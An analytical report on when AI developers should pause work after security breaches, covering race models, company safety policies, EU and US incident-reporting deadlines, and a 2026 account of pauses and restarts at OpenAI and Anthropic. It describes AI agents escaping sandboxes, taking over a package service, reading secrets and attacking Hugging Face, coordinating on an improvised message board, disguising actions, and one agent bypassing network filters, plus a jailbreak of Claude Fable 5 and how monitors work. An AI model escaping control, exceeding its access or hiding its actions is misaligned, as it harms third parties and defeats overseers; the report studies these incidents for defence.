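A developer can include these leads in its rule for pausing. The top place passed from one company to another nine times in the 917 days to September 2026, or about once every 102 days, so a ten-day pause has roughly a 10% chance of including such a change. If losing the lead then cost $250m, the risk would add $25m to the $122m cost of the pause and raise the threshold for stopping from 20% to 23%. Competition alone would decide the question only if a company valued the lead at several times $250m. Fear of competitors could still decide it if executives, who usually cannot see a rival's release schedule, overestimate how quickly the rival will move.

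### OpenAI's lead after the August pause

OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 167 points, about 4.5 more than Claude Fable 5, a lead equal to nearly four months of progress at the average pace. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that the model might be OpenAI's last major one for a while, given the company's decision to slow development. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

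OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI made the comparison itself, and IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered only 113. Still, OpenAI was clearly competitive.

This one case shows that a developer can pause part of its work for two weeks and then take the lead, but it proves little else. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good Astra would have been, or when it would have appeared, without the pause. Much of its training may already have been complete. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer and Meta delayed a model, so OpenAI was not the only developer to slow down. A company with a 4.5-point margin could also keep its place through a delay that would have made a weaker company lose its own.

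### Rivals in company safety policies

Two leading developers take competitors into account in their rules for when to hold back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company manages the risk of catastrophe from its models. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, an AI policy publication, covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

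The reasoning resembles the case in the race model where everyone's capability is public and the leader's caution depends on its lead. A careful developer that stops while careless ones continue may make the world less safe, because the careless ones then build the most capable systems. But if every company adopts the same rule, those behind never pause, and the leader pauses only when its lead is comfortable. The median lead between companies lasts 12 weeks, so executives could nearly always argue that theirs was too small to pause.

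The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions require more than pointing to a competitor, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so this provision may be changed or removed.

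Both clauses concern the danger of a model's abilities, not the possibility that an intruder has altered it. A developer that suspects tampering can therefore pause without violating its policy, whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic also showed that it was willing to delay for other reasons in November, when it postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, half the median lead between companies.

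### Stolen weights and the urge to speed up

A company that is four months ahead of a competitor may lose that lead overnight if the competitor steals its latest model, and some people would take that as a reason to work faster.

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as fiction and published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, depicts the pressure to continue after a security breach. Chinese agents steal the weights of the most advanced model from an invented American company, which makes both sides feel more strongly that they are in an arms race. The US government tightens security at the company, but development continues. Later, evidence emerges that a newer model cannot be trusted, and officials have to decide whether to slow down with China close behind. In one of the story's two endings they continue and lose control of AI, and in the other they slow down and keep control.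 Because the scenario is fictional, it illustrates the pressure but is not evidence that governments would respond this way.

The race model supports the prediction that a theft would make the leader less careful. If capabilities are public, e is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the theft cuts its lead to 0.3, its safety level also falls to 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

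The opposite view is that speed is useless until the systems are secure, since a thief who still has access can copy the next model too. A developer that carries on for 12 weeks gains 12 weeks of new lead if the thief has gone, and none if the thief is copying every checkpoint. A developer that first stops for two weeks and evicts the thief gains ten weeks in either case. Carrying on therefore gains more lead on average only if the chance that the thief still has access is below 2/12, or about 17%. Over 26 weeks, this threshold falls to about 8%. If the eviction has only a 50% chance of working, the 12-week threshold rises to about 29%.

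The calculation assumes that the thief can use what it steals. Running and improving a large model takes many GPUs and considerable expertise, so a criminal group might gain far less from the weights than a rival state would. If the thief is a criminal group, the case for rushing is also weaker, because the victim has lost less of its lead than it fears. If the thief is a capable state, the victim has the most reason to hurry, but the thief is also most likely to still have access to its systems.

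### Proposals for joint pauses

If all the leading developers pause together, none falls behind the others. Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements that move teams away from the equilibrium, and suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects or common aims. In the example with two teams, an agreement to keep to total safety would double each team's expected payoff, but each would still gain a little by cheating, so the agreement needs some way to check compliance.

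The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, both made the case for coordination. The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Evaluators inside each company could do the checking that an agreement needs, since they would see whether a training run had really stopped. But neither company's commitment included a promise to slow down by any particular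 amount.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied three days after the essay that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can delay without an agreement, but Meta had no lead to protect. Its Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154 on Epoch AI's list in July, 8 points behind Claude Fable 5. Competitive pressure is strongest on companies near the front, where a short delay can change who is ahead.

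President Trump opposed any slowdown. He said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported, and later that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. At the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Without his government's support, companies would have to rely on each other's promises. An agreement between competitors to limit their output could also face a challenge under competition law.

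Developers outside the agreement would keep working during a pause. This matters little if the pause lasts two weeks, which would use up 7% of the average American lead over Chinese models, but a joint pause of six months would use up most of that lead. Six months is also longer than the general gap with open models on the more generous measure.

A breach at a single company is a poor trigger for a joint pause. If five developers stopped for ten days, at a cost of $122m each, the total would be $610m, though four of them might have no intruder. An attacker could also stop all five by faking signs of a breach at one. A joint pause makes more sense when the breach is in a dependency that all five share. Each developer then has its own reason to stop and look for intruders, and an agreement would only have to assure them that the others were not using the time to get ahead.

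## Reporting deadlines, compliance dates and launch dates

A developer knows many important dates in advance, though usually not when a rival will release its next model. A reporting clock is a legal time limit for telling an authority, investors or customers about an incident. A compliance date is the day from which a product must meet a law's requirements. A launch date is one the company chooses or promises to customers or investors. No reporting clock requires a developer to continue or stop development, but compliance dates and launch dates can make a pause much more expensive.

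### Seven reporting clocks

Seven sets of rules matter most to an AI developer that operates in Europe and the United States, and four of them are European. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. The chairs who drafted its security chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. NIS2 is a directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, including cloud computing and data centres. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products, and the GDPR covers personal data.

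In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models. A rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, applies to companies with listed shares.

| Rule | Trigger | First reports due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the developer's model | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
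| NIS2 | A significant incident at a company in a listed sector | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | The national authority or incident response team |
| Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | An exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | The national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
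| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent case |
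| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined largely as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| SEC rule | A listed company's decision that a cyber incident is material | Four business days after the decision | Investors, through a public filing |

Most of these reporting periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident. The Code's starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the SEC's starts only when the company decides the incident is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The practitioner's guide *NIS2 Incident Reporting* warns that NIS2 deadlines run through weekends and advises companies to activate a crisis team within 30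 minutes.

### Which rules cover theft and tampering

The Code is the only one of the seven that lists theft of weights as reportable even if nobody is hurt. It counts exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the weights by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself, so an intruder who opened the weights but copied nothing could trigger the deadline.

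The clause applies only if the developer's model was involved, directly or indirectly, in bringing about the breach. That describes OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face better than it describes an outsider who copies a file. But the glossary expressly includes unauthorised actors, so the safer reading is that an outsider's theft counts too. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July if the Code applied to the models it was testing.

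A developer that has not signed the Code has to rely on the AI Act itself. The Act defines a serious incident by four outcomes, which the law firm Latham & Watkins lists as death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights could lead to any of these but is not one itself. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle whether theft alone counts, because it leaves out general-purpose models.

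The California and New York frontier-model laws would rarely apply to a theft. California's SB 53 counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. By the time a stolen model had caused such harm, the developer would long since have decided whether to pause.

Tampering that a developer finds before release is harder to fit under the reporting rules. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Code commits signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development, but a poisoned model that nobody has used may not have caused any of the incidents the Code lists. The Cyber Resilience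 Act would not cover the unreleased model either, but it could apply if the same intruder had reached the tools that build an app already on sale.

NIS2 and the SEC rule are the most likely to cover tampering before release, because both depend partly on the cost to the company. According to ENISA, an incident is significant under NIS2 if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss, or damage to others. For cloud and data-centre companies, a 2024 EU regulation sets the threshold at a direct loss of €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. It also covers incidents that could expose the company's own trade secrets, which would presumably include model weights. NIS2 may not cover a developer that rents all its computing, even though it covers the developer's host.

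The GDPR applies to a breach if the intruder reached personal data, such as customer records or a training set that contains them. It does not cover theft of weights or tampering as such.

### One breach on every clock

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 a developer finds an intruder in its systems. The developer has signed the Code, has shares listed in New York, and rents out computing power in Europe. The intruder's account had access to the weights of a released model, some customer records and the build tools for a desktop app. Staff suspect from the first day that the intruder copied the weights, but investigators need until Monday 1 February to confirm it and find out what else happened.

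| Due | Report | What the developer knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January, 9 a.m. | Early warnings under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | Somebody got in |
| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | Notifications under NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR | Which systems the account could open |
| Friday 15 January | SEC filing, if the company decided on Monday that the breach was material | The same |
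| Saturday 16 January | First report under the Code | Theft of the weights is likely but unproven |
| Friday 5 February | SEC filing, if the company decided only on 1 February | The full account |
| Saturday 13 February | Update under the Code, if the incident remains unresolved | The full account, and the state of repairs |
| Sunday 14 February | Final reports under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | The same |

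The developer has to send six reports in the first five days, more than two weeks before its investigators understand the breach. It sends none to California or New York because nobody has been hurt.

The later deadlines are more flexible. If the incident were still going on in mid-February, the developer would send a NIS2 progress report and then file the final report within a month of handling the incident. The Code allows 60 days after the incident is resolved for its final report. Under the GDPR, a company can supply information in stages.

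If the intruder had only altered the data for an unreleased model, without touching the app's build tools or any customer records, almost none of the deadlines in the table would apply. NIS2 and the SEC rule might still apply, depending on the size of the loss. If neither did, the developer could spend three weeks deciding whether to keep the model and tell no one outside the company during that time.

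### Reporting before the facts are known

European rules let companies report an incident before they have all the facts. In Luxembourg, the regulator ILR accepts an early warning before the company can define the impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant. The Commission's template for incidents under the Code also allows incomplete reports. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer reports what it knows and records what is missing. Reporting under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing.

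Reporting therefore gives no reason to stop work or to carry on. It could take up the time of people who are needed for the response, so *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* says governments should ensure that reporting does not divert resources from handling the incident. If the same five engineers have to trace the intruder and draft six reports, a partial pause may be the easiest way to free other staff to help them.

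Early reporting can also help the developer decide whether to pause. According to Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, under NIS2 the authority should respond within 24 hours of the warning where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, guidance on countermeasures. An authority that has heard from other victims may recognise the intruder's methods. A reply that quick could affect a decision about a two-day stop. It is doubtful whether authorities can respond in that time when many companies report at once, as in October 2026.

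A first statement can also mislead people who act on it, as Fireworks AI's first bulletin did. A developer facing the Thursday deadline could write that the intruder's account could open the weights and that investigators have examined the storage logs for the past ten days. That would remain true whatever investigators found later, while a claim that the weights are safe might turn out to be false.

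Companies also have to coordinate their statements. The Thursday notifications go to several authorities, but an SEC filing is public, so the intruder can read it. The SEC does not require technical details that would hinder the response, and the US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Companies cannot count on that exception, so a developer that wants to watch an intruder quietly should assume it has only four business days after deciding that the breach is material.

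### Whether a pause makes an incident material

A company that halts training for ten days after a breach shows that it takes the breach seriously. Under the rule for pausing, a full stop that costs $122m makes sense only if the expected loss from continuing is larger. A shareholder could later ask why the company did not disclose a risk that it thought was worth $122m to avoid.

US courts judge uncertain events in a similar way. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court weighed the probability of an event against its size relative to the whole company. A stop can therefore be reasonable without being material to investors. If the harm would be $5bn, the threshold for a ten-day stop is a probability of 2.4%, so a developer might stop while believing there is almost certainly no intruder. For a company with $20bn of annual revenue, the pause itself would cost 0.6% of a year's sales.

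Executives who worry that a pause will look like an admission that the breach is material may avoid pausing or put off deciding the question. But continuing doesn't make the breach less material, because investors care about the theft whether or not the developer stopped. Continuing may make it more material if the intruder uses the time to take more.

A developer can weaken the link by pausing often and briefly. If its written procedure requires halting the affected work for a day after any serious alert, a single halt is very weak evidence of what executives believe. The developer should also record its reasons when it pauses, including the probability and the harm it assumed. A note from the first day that puts the chance of an intruder at 5% is better evidence than what someone later remembers in court.

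The cost of a pause could itself count toward the €500,000 reporting threshold under NIS2. At the $12.2m a day assumed earlier, a full stop would reach that amount in a little over an hour. It is unclear whether a loss that a company imposes on itself counts as a direct loss from the incident, but an early warning takes little effort, so a covered company that stops everything should probably send one.

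### Compliance dates that reward an early release

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amended Act has several transition dates, all of them more lenient for products already on the market than for new ones.

| Duty | Applies to new products from | Treatment of products already on the market |
|---|---|---|
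| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Developers had until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Companies had until 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in fields such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
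| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same |

The first two entries are based on the amended *Article 111*. Companies that released a generative product on 1 August 2026 had four extra months to meet the marking rule, but those that released one two days later had no extra time. A company that paused for two weeks in late July could have lost all four months.

The compliance dates for high-risk AI systems are still ahead and can distort decisions more. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if one unit is lawfully on the market before the date, further units of the same type and model also get the grace period.

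A hypothetical small company plans to release software for screening job applicants on 15 November 2027. A week earlier, it finds signs that an intruder altered the model. A four-week pause would cost $1m, while releasing a tampered system would do $10m of harm and still require the pause, so the company should pause if the probability of tampering exceeds 1/11, or 9%. But the pause would also delay the release past 2 December, after which the company would have to spend another $20m to meet the high-risk rules before its first sale. Pausing would then cost $21m, more than the $11m that continuing would cost even if tampering were certain.

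On the company's own figures, it should never pause, although applicants would bear much of the harm. Pausing could be worthwhile if repairing the model would change the design enough to lose the exemption, because continuing would then cost $31m if the suspicion was right. The threshold for pausing would be 21/31, or 68%, still far above 9%.

If the company kept a version from before the breach, it may be able to avoid this problem by selling one unit of that version before 2 December and holding back the suspect one. This works only if the later product counts as the same type and model, so the company should get legal advice on that first. Lawmakers could also extend the date for companies that pause after a reported breach, though some companies might then report doubtful breaches to gain time.

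Frontier developers have less reason to rush. The cut-off for general-purpose models passed in August 2025, and every model released since has had to comply from the start. The remaining dates mainly affect companies that build products on those models, including frontier developers that sell such products themselves.

### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, fines can reach €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20bn of turnover, the maximum is €600m, about five times the cost of the ten-day pause in the earlier example.

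The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the market, but the exclusion for research and development leaves it little basis for ordering a company to halt a training run, even after the company discovers tampering.

The Code comes closer to requiring a stop. Signatories agree to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. A developer could reasonably conclude that a possible backdoor undermines its earlier judgement. But each developer assesses the risks itself, using criteria from its own safety framework, so the strictness of the commitment depends on those criteria.

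### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

An official order can cut off access to a model within days of its launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

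A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department administers export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote the letter, and a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, citing Fortune. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

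No breach had occurred. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's side of a dispute. Anthropic also says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

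Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company also committed to giving the government early access to future models. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to the security commitments. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

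The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. If a disputed weakness in a model's safeguards was enough to prompt such an order, a report that foreign intruders had stolen a model's weights might well prompt one too. That order would restrict the developer's lawful users but could not retrieve the stolen weights.

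An order that covers foreign employees would also affect the response to a breach. Investigators who are foreign nationals might lose access to the model they were examining, perhaps within 90 minutes. A developer can prepare by identifying the responders who would be affected and arranging for others to take over. Keeping the breach secret would be a poor way to avoid this risk, since several reporting periods would already have begun and an authority that learned of the theft from somebody else would have less reason to trust the company.

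Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. This objection is persuasive when the weakness is narrow and other models share it. Theft in progress is a harder case, because a process that takes weeks would come too late. A law could allow a short emergency order and require the government to publish its reasons and review the order within days.

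### Launch dates, listings and customer contracts

A developer can usually move a launch date that it set itself, but a breach may delay the release even after training ends. Under the Code, the developer must update its assessment after a serious incident or near miss that materially undermines the case for a model's safety. It can reuse the parts that still hold. For the evaluations it has to repeat, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Four weeks of lost time at $5m a day would cost $140m, more than the whole ten-day pause. Testers can do some of this work during the investigation if they test a copy of the model that nobody will alter later.

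The reporting itself need not delay the launch. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver its full model report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay.

A company planning a stock market listing has to describe material risks in its prospectus for investors. If it finds an intruder three weeks before the sale, it can disclose a breach it does not yet understand or postpone the sale. Executives may be tempted to call the breach minor and continue as normal. That could keep the sale on schedule, but buyers could sue if the breach later proved serious. Postponing would mean paying fees and perhaps getting a worse share price. The company should count those costs in K, but the listing does not lower the chance that the intruder is still there.

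Customer contracts have a similar effect. If missing a promised delivery would trigger a $30m penalty, the cost of the ten-day stop rises from $122m to $152m, and with $500m of harm at stake the threshold rises from 20% to 23%. A penalty of $300m would raise it to 46%. Contracts may also set reporting deadlines shorter than the legal ones, so a developer needs to know before a breach which customers it must call first.

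Contract terms can also make a pause easier. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers could switch to them. Greenberg Traurig advised those customers to check their promises to their own customers, their data-handling rules and any validation requirements before rerouting work. A developer could settle those questions when it signs the contract by naming an earlier model as an acceptable substitute, which would make it much less costly to hold back a suspect model.

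Companies can also keep launch pressure away from the people who judge the risk. The Code presumes that a signatory has divided responsibility for systemic risk properly if it meets several conditions. Larger companies, for example, must have a senior executive who monitors how the company manages that risk and is not also responsible for research or products. After a breach, a company could let this executive delay a release without the agreement of the team trying to meet the launch deadline.

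## How OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted work in 2026

Laws set deadlines for reporting a breach, but they don't specify what a developer must show before it restarts work. In 2026 developers decided that for themselves. OpenAI made that decision three times in under three months. After each of the first two restarts, its agents got past their restrictions again, once within about a day and once after about three weeks. Anthropic stopped a narrower range of work.

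### The restart on 7 July

After agents took over its package service, OpenAI rebuilt the service without the weakness the agents had used. The new version went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

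Three failed attempts are weak evidence that no other route exists when so many agents are looking for one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If 20,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a new route, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 86%. That agent could then share the route with the others on their improvised message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

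In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but agents had made another by the evening of 8 July. Whoever approves a restart needs to see every earlier warning about the system, including those that other teams received.

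### What OpenAI stopped after the attack

On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account for themselves.

OpenAI then stopped work in several steps:

- On 20 July it blocked the evaluation from running anywhere, and cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks.
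- It halted the use of frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access.
- By 23 July it had shut down all reported work on the family of internal models behind most of the attack, and locked down their weights.
- By 25 July it had stopped training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which staff had only just identified.

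Stopping everything is hard when a research group keeps many copies of a model, as the last item shows. A developer needs a current list of its checkpoints and the jobs that use them, or it will miss some when it orders a stop.

These steps did not affect work that neither ran code nor accessed the internet. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed tasks one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra, its next flagship model, were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This order helps because researchers need to run a model to find out whether it still misbehaves. But safety tests can themselves be dangerous, as the July evaluation was, so they need the same restrictions as other work.

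### The two-week pause and the largest run

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them itself (red-teaming), and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and meanwhile ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. The large run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

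OpenAI reported great cost and delay but gave no figures. The earlier example of a developer with 100,000 GPUs gives some idea of how such costs arise. If reinforcement learning uses 20% of the cluster and those machines stand idle for two weeks, the wasted computing costs about $20m. If the release cannot go ahead without that work, the developer also loses two weeks, worth $70m. Pausing all work would cost $171m, so pausing a fifth of it can cost more than half as much. The developer could use the idle GPUs for something else but could not recover the time.

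The pause did not keep OpenAI from taking the lead with Astra in September. The pause's effect on safety is harder to judge and depends on what the company changed before restarting work.

### The conditions for the August restart

OpenAI described several new requirements on 18 August. Code from models or other untrusted sources must run in a more strongly isolated sandbox. Network controls should hold even if an agent takes over one task or supporting service. OpenAI also began removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing privileges, which are access rights that an account keeps even when it doesn't need them.

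OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These review the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to clear the alarm or pause the activity.

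The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On 19 July, it would have required responders to clear the alert or pause the evaluation by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. This assumes that the alert would have received the highest priority, though it reported only unusual calls to an identity system.

Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, although OpenAI notes that the figure varies substantially between tasks. In the earlier example, the developer spends $7.2m a day on computing. If half of that goes to models using tools, monitoring costs $720,000 a day, and 169 days of it cost as much as one ten-day full stop. If the share is a tenth, monitoring costs $144,000 a day and takes more than two years to cost as much. A developer could justify the expense if monitoring let it replace one full stop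 every few months with a short halt of a single run.

Two things cast doubt on how much the monitoring can catch. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but researchers had improved the monitors' ability to spot this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so the test favours the monitors. According to Fortune (2026), research from Anthropic and others has also shown that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

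Agents can also tamper with the record. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained actions an agent had disguised as something else, all on a small scale. OpenAI observed no attempt that changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. Both findings can be true if the monitors read a separate copy. A developer that relies on monitoring has to make sure its agents cannot write to that copy.

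OpenAI also tested Astra itself, using the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and adding decoy systems that a cheating model might attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, but Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it applies to only one model, and OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Three weeks after the restart, a different research model caused the next incident.

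### The escape on 20 September

OpenAI had given an agent in a training run a search task and a stored copy of the web, but no live internet access. When its searches did not find the answer, the agent began testing the network. It found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to exchange messages with a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that, after a successful trial, the agent sent 18 questions, 14 containing clues from its task and four asking how to gain wider access to the web.

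Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

The agent appears to have done little harm in those two and a half hours. In July, however, agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator control of several groups of servers, so an agent could have made considerable progress in that time.

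OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before restarting, it required further red-teaming and confirmation that it had closed the gap. It added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the escape. It decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

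The pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in the headline start from the escape. OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause afterwards, no later than 26 September, so the wider pause lasted between five and 11 days.

### What September shows about the August restart

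OpenAI had written a safety case, a document that argues why the work was safe enough and states the assumptions behind that argument. OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. The requirement to pause within 30 minutes was also not met.

The August conditions therefore seem well designed but insufficiently tested. OpenAI wanted network controls that would still work if one part failed, yet a single gap let the agent exchange messages with the outside. A drill would probably have exposed the problem with the automatic stop. If staff deliberately trigger an alert on a run that uses 1,000 GPUs and halt it for an hour, the lost computing costs $3,000.

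OpenAI's tests before the October restart support the same reading. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Some of these weaknesses probably existed in August, when OpenAI red-teamed its environments for two weeks.

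One argument for the August restart is that nobody can find every flaw in advance and that monitoring caught the agent quickly. This is a fair reason to restart in stages, with runs that staff can stop, but it is less convincing for the largest run, where OpenAI had most to lose if staff could not stop it.

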